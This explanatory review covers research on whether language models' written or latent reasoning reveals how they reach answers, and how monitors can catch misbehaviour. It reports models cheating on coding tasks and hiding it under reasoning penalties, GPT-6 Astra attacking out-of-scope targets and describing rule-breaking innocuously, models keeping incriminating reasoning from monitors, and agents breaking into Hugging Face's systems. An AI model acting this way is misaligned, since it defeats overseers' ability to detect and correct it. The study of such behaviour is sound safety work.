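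Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's description reveals what caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a mark had always indicated the right answer, then put the mark on a wrong one. When Qwen chose wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, and asked a judge to work out the same thing from the NLA's description. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In a study they cite, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

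An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried translating the average of many neighbouring activations instead. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at the start of an answer. In another task, where Qwen had made up a record after a tool failed, averaging led the descriptions to indicate more often that the record was fake, until the average began to include text outside the invented passage.

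## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Researchers have to train a natural language autoencoder to turn activations into sentences, but they can read a model's written reasoning directly. Checking that reasoning is just as hard, so most researchers test it indirectly. They change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and if it does, check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

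### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the professor's opinion probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention that opinion as a reason. If the chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for B, it omits this influence.

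The researcher does this with many questions, discards those where the model didn't switch to the hinted answer, and calculates

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning relies on the hint / all switched answers

If the hint switches 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning relies on it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They swayed models with suggested answers, and with worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, and found that the models' reasoning didn't mention these influences. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate of acknowledging the hints in these tests was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to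 be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young then tried similar hints on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, some of them from early 2026. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning behind each changed answer and judged whether it depended on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7%. This share had little to do with a model's size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

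These figures look much better than Chen's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was in both and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks its scores differ mainly because his hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young scored the same answers with a second method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

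| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the data gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

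The gap is largest for the professor hint. A model might write that the professor favours B, say that it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet might not, because the text mentions the hint without giving it as the reason. A mention is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model noticed the hint, but an auditor who wants to learn why the model chose B would need text that gives the hint as the reason.

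By Sonnet's count, models most often mentioned the hints that involved breaking rules and least often mentioned those that appealed to consistency or authority. We would expect the opposite if models left hints out mainly to hide misconduct.

Whether a reader learns about the hint also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero, so someone who read only its final answers would not have known that a hint was involved.

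Hint tests have two weaknesses. Young ran each question once without the hint and once with it. Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some of the switches may have been accidents that the reasoning could not have explained. The tests also detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, which is failing to mention an influence that the researcher planted. A model that credits the professor might still describe the rest of its reasoning falsely.

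### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

An overseer rarely needs a full account of a model's computation. They are more likely to need to know whether the model cheated, and its written reasoning may show this even if it omits many influences on the answer.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making them appear complete. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, a monitor that read only the code caught about 60% of the model's most common tricks. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

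Melody Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, turned this kind of comparison into a set of standard tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they work. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about what the first one did:

| Type of test | Example of a question for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Did the hint influence the answer? |
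| Process | Which theorem did the model use to solve the problem? |
| Outcome | Did the model cheat on the programming task? |

The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that accuses every model of cheating scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the honest work. An acknowledgement rate doesn't penalize indiscriminate crediting in this way, so a model that credited every hint it saw would score 100%, whether or not the hints had affected its answers.

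Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better with access to a model's reasoning than with its actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. These results depend on the monitor as well as the model.

The reasoning is especially useful for distinguishing a mistake from a knowing violation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of the exercise. In a set of runs where such attacks were especially likely, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning. In some runs it asked for permission, received only automated replies, recognized them as automated in its reasoning, and went ahead anyway. Without the reasoning, its actions could have looked like a misunderstanding.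 Astra also often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected what it did.

### When a model needs to write

Many hint tests use questions the model could answer without writing anything. The text may then be a rationalization of an answer the network has already computed. In a second 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues argued that monitoring fails in these cases but works on tasks too long for one forward pass.

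In the few experiments that clearly met this condition, monitors caught all or nearly all of what they were meant to detect, which supported the argument. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) documents failures that rationalization cannot explain.

Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need the text to reach its answer without needing it for the particular thing a monitor wants to detect. For example, a model diagnosing a patient from symptoms, laboratory results and age might have to write out the conversion of the laboratory results into familiar units, then take age into account in a single forward pass at the end. The written reasoning would be necessary, but it would not have to mention age. Alternatively, age might subtly affect every step without any step being about age. Bürger and colleagues would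 expect the text to reveal the influence of age only if the model had to devote many consecutive forward passes to age.

A security flaw slipped into a long program would be a similar case. Bürger and colleagues measured how often this happens with ordinary facts about a patient. They used cases of thyroid disease, with 22 facts about each patient and ten possible diagnoses, and removed one fact at a time. For each version of a case they sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought. They then calculated

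R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct answers when the prompt includes the fact and p₀ is the share when it doesn't. Suppose Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs that mention the patient's sex and 40% of those that don't. Then R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20, so the patient's sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first group. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 2% of those answers, its score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means that the reasoning mentions the influence at least as often as R requires.

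To rule out rationalization, the researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers on average, and an entry marked "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The scores for both were close to zero. Models often copy out all the facts at the start, so a fact counted only if the judge, another language model, found that the reasoning used it. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

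The researchers next tested whether these facts affected the answer only after the reasoning was written. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the preferred answer had settled. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the vectors for the reasoning unchanged, and made the model answer immediately. If a final forward pass were enough for the fact to influence the answer, its effect should have been about as large as usual. It was only 7% as large for the patient's sex and 14% for the entry about thyroxine. The facts therefore worked mainly by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it, though the model didn't name them as reasons. Perhaps they led the model to consider one diagnosis sooner than another, but the researchers leave the mechanism open.

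This is the best evidence in these studies that reasoning can be both necessary and misleadingly incomplete. It comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, on tasks that gave them nothing to hide. The calculation also assumes that a fact with a measurable effect is important enough to mention in the reasoning. Planning to sabotage a company would probably take more dedicated thought than taking a patient's sex into account, so the study doesn't show that such a plan could stay out of the text. It does narrow the argument from necessity, which now holds only if the model needs to write about the specific thing an overseer is looking for.

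### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A chain of thought may also continue after the network has settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues compared each step of the written reasoning with how settled the network's answer was at that point, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems.

They divided each text into steps and applied the logit lens to the model's vectors at the end of every step. If the lens gave the token for the correct answer a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. They also recorded whether the text had stated the answer by then. For example, if a text has ten steps, the lens detects the answer from step 4 onward, and the text first states it at step 10, the two measures agree only on steps 1 to 3 and step 10, or 40% of the steps. The average agreement across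 all models and problems was 61.9%.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, consisted of steps where the lens's reading hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing other steps did. When they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer, it was right 7.8 percentage points more often if the cut came at one of these steps than at a random step. This difference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random cut may come before the model has found the answer.

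The 61.9% doesn't measure how much of the reasoning is true, because working written out by someone who already knows the answer, such as a teacher, can still be correct. The lens also tracks only the token for the correct answer, so it can miss cases where the model has settled on a wrong answer or holds the answer in another form. Patchscopes, another method of decoding vectors, matched the lens on about three quarters of steps. When the researchers removed the answer's direction from the vectors, up to 55% of answers in one setting switched between correct and incorrect, so the lens was detecting something the model used.

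Agreement tended to be lowest where writing helped most (a correlation of −0.42). This is the study's most awkward result for the argument from necessity. One would expect a model that relied on its reasoning to settle on an answer late. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. In a related study, Siddharth Boppana and colleagues found that models committed to an answer early mainly on easier tasks, as one would expect if the argument were right.

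In practice, a reader can't easily tell which steps matter. Li and colleagues asked three language models to classify disagreements from the text alone. The three mostly agreed with one another, but in 82% of the cases their label differed from the common label the lens had suggested. The text looked much the same whether or not the model still needed it, and the researchers had to examine the vectors to find the difference.

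### When the words become strange

In all these cases, people can understand the reasoning, though it may not be accurate. Sometimes they can't understand it at all. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 that included the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* collects examples of this vocabulary, which people online call Thinkish. In o3's reasoning, "watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage and "cunning" means getting around a constraint. A monitor could learn these words like any other slang. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadows", seem to change meaning between passages, and some combinations are impossible to interpret.

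The essay compares this to how human languages change. Speakers shorten and merge words, but only as far as listeners can still follow them, which slows the change. Old English took about a thousand years to become unreadable to ordinary English speakers. A model's reasoning has no such listeners, so its language could drift much faster.

The drift has not been steady so far. The essay describes o3 as the extreme case and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively easier to read, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. DeepSeek's models sometimes switch into Chinese partway through a proof, while Claude's and Gemini's reasoning has mostly stayed in plain English.

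It is hard to tell from the text whether strange passages help a model. They could be shorthand that the model understands when it reads them back, filler like the rows of dots, or a by-product of training that doesn't help at all. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Arun Jose's 2025 study of illegible reasoning used a language model to look for meaningless text. But one model may find no meaning in a passage that another can understand.

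*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a more direct test, on models trained by reinforcement learning with answers that software can check. The researchers take a model's reasoning about a maths problem, cut it off before the answer, and hide the problem. They then ask other models to predict the answer from what remains. In another version, a model tries to do this from its own kind of reasoning. If it could predict answers from passages that other models couldn't use, the passages would contain a private shorthand. If it couldn't either, they would be more like filler or noise.

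*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* notes that a model's reasoning can make sense locally but skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A weaker monitor, or a person, might understand every sentence and still not see how one follows from another.

Reasoning that is hard to read can be translated. When OpenAI reported on misaligned behaviour by some of its agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of their reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). Readers can then follow the text, but they also have to trust the translation, as they do with the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. The original reasoning is still in words, though, so a second translator can work from it.

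### Training on the reasoning

Developers could try to correct bad reasoning by penalising it. When Baker and colleagues tried this on the model that cheated at programming, the model kept cheating but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. The penalty had made the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating, which is why many researchers advise developers to monitor reasoning but not train on it.

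A rule against training on the text doesn't remove all of the pressure. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* lists several ways it can return:

- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model not to give certain answers may also stop it from writing about them in its reasoning.
- Each token costs money, so developers have a reason to favour models that do more work in their layers and write less.
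- If developers fix the problems they see in the reasoning, the problems that remain will be the ones that don't appear there.

The last of these doesn't require a model to intend deception, because developers would select for it by fixing only the problems they could see.

Training on a model's reasoning does not have to make that reasoning worse. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites earlier attempts to improve monitorability by training on edited reasoning, by rewarding models when a monitor could read them correctly, and by giving feedback on whether a model's reasoning helped to predict its behaviour in altered situations. Li and colleagues note that the last method has improved faithfulness in controlled settings. The difference is probably that Baker's penalty applied to text that looked bad, whereas these methods reward text that gives an observer correct information about the model's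 behaviour.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may also affect different properties differently. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. At the largest size, the share of disagreements in which the model kept writing after settling on its answer fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share of strong contradictions between the vectors and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to detect the first problem would have targeted the wrong one after the training.

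### GPT-6 Astra writes less

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It had used Guan's tests to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
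| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. On three of the tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of equal length.

The gap remained on two others. In one, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, as in the hint experiments. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which partly explains its higher score when the monitor saw no reasoning.

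OpenAI also found that, in programming tasks a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the rule. Astra was more likely to describe the same sort of thing as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. Astra's sentences were legible, unlike o3's vocabulary, but a reader would learn less from them than from Sol's. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate.

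Astra's shorter reasoning is consistent with how much it can do without writing any reasoning at all. AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long people take to solve them, and estimated Astra's limit without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The argument from serial depth therefore applies to fewer tasks than it did. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes keep incriminating reasoning out of the text, but they found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

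OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra is harder to monitor. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it during training. If so, a developer can follow the usual advice against grading reasoning and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor.

The company released Astra anyway, saying that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, though the comparison with Sol above didn't involve any such instruction. Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests, but doesn't regard them as substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

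OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, says the results "underscore the importance" of methods that look beyond the chain of thought. The company is investigating several options, including monitors that read activations. It says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

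### What other developers report

Similar concerns apply to models other than Astra. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" but described its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful Mythos models. It also continues to find unfaithful reasoning in its tests, although less of it in more powerful models.

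These statements are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests and definitions. For legibility, Davies and Bearman recommend a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and of the three companies only Google DeepMind reports something like it. For faithfulness, Davies and Bearman recommend several tests, since no single one covers every failure. Giving the model a hint can reveal a rationalization, damaging its written reasoning can show whether the model depends on it, and paraphrasing the reasoning can expose a message hidden in the exact wording. None of the three companies publishes a full set of these tests.

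Outsiders usually can't repeat the companies' tests because they don't have the raw reasoning. Companies have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving it to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment.

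In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said that its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system, and the models involved came before Astra's public release.

Davies and Bearman also want outsiders to see the relevant details of a model's architecture, because the written reasoning alone can't show how much reasoning happens outside it. News reports claimed that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, and it is quite confident that no change in architecture explains Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the reports alarmed them even if the design hadn't made Astra itself harder to monitor. They feared that other companies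 would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

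## What is lost when reasoning moves from words to vectors?

Researchers have built small models that reason entirely in vectors and write only the answer. Most of these started as ordinary language models, so researchers can train one copy of the original model to reason in words and another to reason in vectors, then compare what an overseer can find out about each.

### Passing on a vector instead of a word

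Suppose John writes 20 pages a day and wants to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in text might write 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60, then answer 60 days.

After each step, only the chosen token goes back to the first layer. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues sent back the last layer's vector instead, in a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought":

| Kind of reasoning | How one step leads to the next |
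|---|---|
| Written | Last vector → scores → one token → that token's vector → first layer |
| Latent | Last vector → first layer |

After a fixed number of latent steps, often six, the model goes back to tokens to write its answer. Each latent step passes through all the layers, so unlike six dots, six latent steps allow as much sequential computation as six written tokens.

Latent reasoning is harder to train than reasoning in words. Developers can show a model the text "3 × 400 = 1200", but nobody knows which vector the model should use for that step. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on final answers alone, with no target vectors for the steps in between. It did no better than a version without reasoning steps. Most of the training signal reached only the first latent step, so the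 later steps learned little.

Coconut avoids this problem by starting from written reasoning. The model first learns to write every step. Training then replaces the first written step with vectors, later the first two, and so on until no written steps are left.

CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one network in two roles. As a teacher it writes out its steps, and as a student it uses vectors instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe its training as minimising three errors. With the weights they list, the total is

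L = L_teacher + L_student + 20 × L_match

L_teacher is the error in predicting the written steps and the answer. L_student is the error in predicting the answer after the latent steps. L_match measures how much the activations in the teacher and student roles differ at the colon just before the answer. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's state at that point, but no loss term requires the student's first vector to represent 3 × 400.

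SIM-CoT, by Xilin Wei and colleagues, ties each vector to a written step. During training, a separate decoder has to reconstruct the first step from the first vector, the second from the second, and so on, and its error is added to the training loss as a fourth term. After training, people can run the decoder on each vector and read what it writes.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, still write tokens but compute more before each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times, so each vector goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This gives the network the depth of an eight-layer network with only four layers of weights. If the number of loops is fixed, so is the amount of sequential computation between tokens, whereas Coconut can go through many full passes without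 writing a token.

### Seventeen bits or 32,768

Vectors appeal to developers partly because a vector can hold much more information than a word. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so one token can convey at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. Each of its vectors has 2,048 numbers. If each number is stored in 16 bits, one vector can hold 32,768 bits, as much as about 1,900 tokens.

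Both figures are upper limits. English is predictable, so most tokens convey far fewer than 17 bits. The network probably uses an even smaller share of the vector's 32,768 bits, since many of them record tiny differences between numbers that may have no effect on later layers. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the bits per number that survive noise, and nobody knows how many that is for a given model. They also point out that the extra capacity can fill with noise, accidental correlations or patterns that have drifted from what the model learned from language.

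The comparison also overstates what a model loses by writing, because later passes can still use attention to reach the vectors at earlier positions.

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B whose results show that capacity is a poor guide to performance. One version reasoned in six latent vectors, which could hold nearly 200,000 bits. Another wrote out its reasoning in more than 150 tokens per question, and 150 tokens could convey about 2,600 bits. On GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems, the version that reasoned in words got 64.1% right and the latent version 42.5%. Writing 150 tokens also gave the version that reasoned in words 150 passes through the network, compared with six for the latent version.

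When Zhao and colleagues cut the written reasoning off after six tokens, accuracy fell to 10.3%, so the vectors did more per step. But the test favours the vectors, because the model that reasons in words had never learned to do so in six tokens, and a sentence cut off that early may not contain a single result.

### Catching a borrowed answer

To find out what monitors lose without text, Ferreira and colleagues adapted the hint tests that researchers use on ordinary reasoning models. Each hint was a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A monitor received only the run with the hint and had to determine whether the model had relied on it, meaning its answer had changed to the hinted one.

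The hint was always correct, which makes the test harder because a model that gives the right answer might have worked it out for itself. If the hint were wrong, a model that gave the hinted answer would almost certainly have taken it from the hint, and a monitor could tell from the answer alone.

Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one wrote its reasoning, and two used latent reasoning (CODI and SIM-CoT). The questions came from GSM8k, which contains arithmetic word problems, and ECQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. For arithmetic, the written reasoning was only equations, since this type of model did worse when it wrote full sentences.

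At first the latent models were poor subjects for the experiment. Given the right answer to an arithmetic problem, CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7%, and SIM-CoT's fell by about as much. The researchers therefore trained all four models further on questions with hints until they used them. This hardly changed how well the models did without hints:

| Model | Arithmetic, no hint | Arithmetic, with hint | Common sense, no hint | Common sense, with hint |
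|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.3% | 99.6% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 59.5% | 98.6% | 63.2% | 95.5% |
| CODI | 54.4% | 94.5% | 65.8% | 96.3% |
| SIM-CoT | 54.5% | 93.4% | 63.4% | 98.8% |

Both kinds of reasoning more than doubled accuracy on arithmetic, and written reasoning did a little better than latent reasoning. Neither helped with common sense. The researchers saved each model at several points during the extra training to compare monitors on models that differed in how often they relied on hints.

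They then tried several monitors. One was Qwen3-14B, an open model prompted but not trained for the task, which read the written reasoning. Another was a language model trained on labelled examples, which read the question and any text the monitored model had produced. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the researchers also gave a version of this trained monitor the ten most likely tokens for each latent vector, according to the logit lens. The last monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer.

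They scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random case of reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The figures below are approximate averages, worked out from the scores the researchers report on new sets of questions and the changes they report from the original sets:

| Model | Task | Trained reader, visible text | Trained reader, with logit-lens words | Probe at the answer |
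|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Arithmetic | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Written reasoning | Arithmetic | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| CODI | Arithmetic | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SIM-CoT | Arithmetic | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| No reasoning | Common sense | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | Common sense | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | Common sense | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | Common sense | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

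In arithmetic, written reasoning often revealed that a model had taken its answer from a hint. One model's equations led to 80, but it answered 60. The answer contradicted the last equation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and only 4% of other cases. Even without training, Qwen3-14B scored about 0.88.

Common-sense questions make it easier to argue for any option, so the reasoning rarely conflicted with the answer. The chosen option was missing from the text in 26% of cases of reliance and 7% of other cases. To check that a mismatch between reasoning and answer was what mattered, the researchers replaced the reasoning in cases of reliance with reasoning from a random question, and the trained reader's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

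The logit lens helped only where the vectors produced recognisable words. In arithmetic, it often returned numbers from the calculation. On common-sense questions, CODI's most frequent tokens included "typically", "especially" and "generally", which are no use to a monitor. Although SIM-CoT's decoder was trained with each vector matched to a written step, it produced nearly the same phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector on common-sense questions and barely improved on the visible text.

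### How much the comparison can support

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words or vectors. Their arithmetic results with the probe fit this conclusion well, with all four models between 0.90 and 0.91.

But the probe used the answer, not the reasoning, and it did best on common-sense questions put to the model that doesn't reason. It may be detecting a sign that the network copied its answer from the prompt, which would be useful to an overseer but wouldn't mean that anyone could read the latent steps. When the researchers limited the monitors to the reasoning, scores for common sense were generally lower. In arithmetic, reading the text mostly worked better than probing when the reasoning was written, and probing worked better than the logit lens when it was latent.

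Some of the other scores may have little to do with reasoning either. On arithmetic, a trained reader that saw only the question and the answer still scored 0.81 to 0.87. It could have done this by learning which questions were too hard for the model to answer without help.

The kind of reasoning did seem to matter when the questions changed. On a new set of arithmetic problems, the probe's scores fell by no more than 0.05. On new questions about social situations, they fell by 0.05 for written reasoning and 0.06 for no reasoning, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's probe then scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Overseers usually have to apply a monitor to situations it wasn't trained on, so this is a disadvantage for latent reasoning, at least in these models.

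Training the models to use hints allows a fair comparison, since they would otherwise have relied on hints at very different rates. This training may also have made their use of hints unusually easy to detect. In arithmetic, 80% of the extra training examples contained a correct hint, which could teach a model with one billion parameters to simply copy the hint. In the study by Bürger and colleagues, a patient's sex changed Qwen3-8B's diagnoses. That influence was subtler, and nobody had trained it into the model.

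The probe and the trained readers also learned from examples labelled by whether they showed reliance. An overseer looking for an unfamiliar kind of sabotage has no such examples, whereas Qwen3-14B needed only written reasoning and an instruction. The experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that an overseer with full access to a model may lose little when the text disappears, if they know what they are looking for and can collect examples of it.

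### Are the latent steps readable?

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, they conclude that latent vectors are compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They compared a model's latent vectors with the vectors of an equivalent model that wrote its reasoning, and found similar geometric patterns. A simple linear conversion turned the latent vectors into close approximations of the other model's vectors. When they applied the model's usual final step to the latent vectors, the top token matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time.

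These results show that the vectors contain information related to the written steps. But both sets of vectors come from the same questions, so some similarity would be likely even if the latent model solved the problems differently.

To test use, Chang and colleagues changed the vectors:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
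| Nudge an early vector in a direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace the latent vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Removing the vectors changed only about one answer in ten, far fewer than we would expect if they held the reasoning that produced the answers. Swapping in another problem's vectors changed almost no answers, while swapping in its written reasoning changed nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues stress that 48.3% of the latent swaps moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% of the written ones, but the latent swaps rarely changed the answer itself. Nudging the latent vectors can steer the model, but the researchers chose the direction for its effect on the answer, so it needn't correspond to any step of reasoning.

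In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used better controls to test two well-known claims about latent steps. Hao and colleagues had reported that Coconut explores several routes at once when it has to work out which category something belongs to from facts such as "every A is a B". After one latent step, the model's scores seemed to spread over several categories it could reach next, and after a second step they concentrated on those that led to the goal. Shen and colleagues had reported that CODI's vectors contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

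Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 by each method and added a control called Pause-as-thought. The control has the same training stages as Coconut, but uses learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding vectors back. Like dots, the placeholders carry no results from one step to the next. If feeding vectors back caused the search pattern, the control shouldn't have shown it.

The control showed the same pattern. But when the researchers kept Coconut's vectors and changed the order of its training stages, the pattern reversed, although accuracy stayed at 96%. In arithmetic, intermediate results were easier to find in the control than in CODI, even though the control solved only 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%. Someone who judged these two models by how much working could be read from their vectors would have picked the less accurate one.

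The researchers then removed the latent steps and tested each model again:

| Model | Routes, intact | Routes, steps removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

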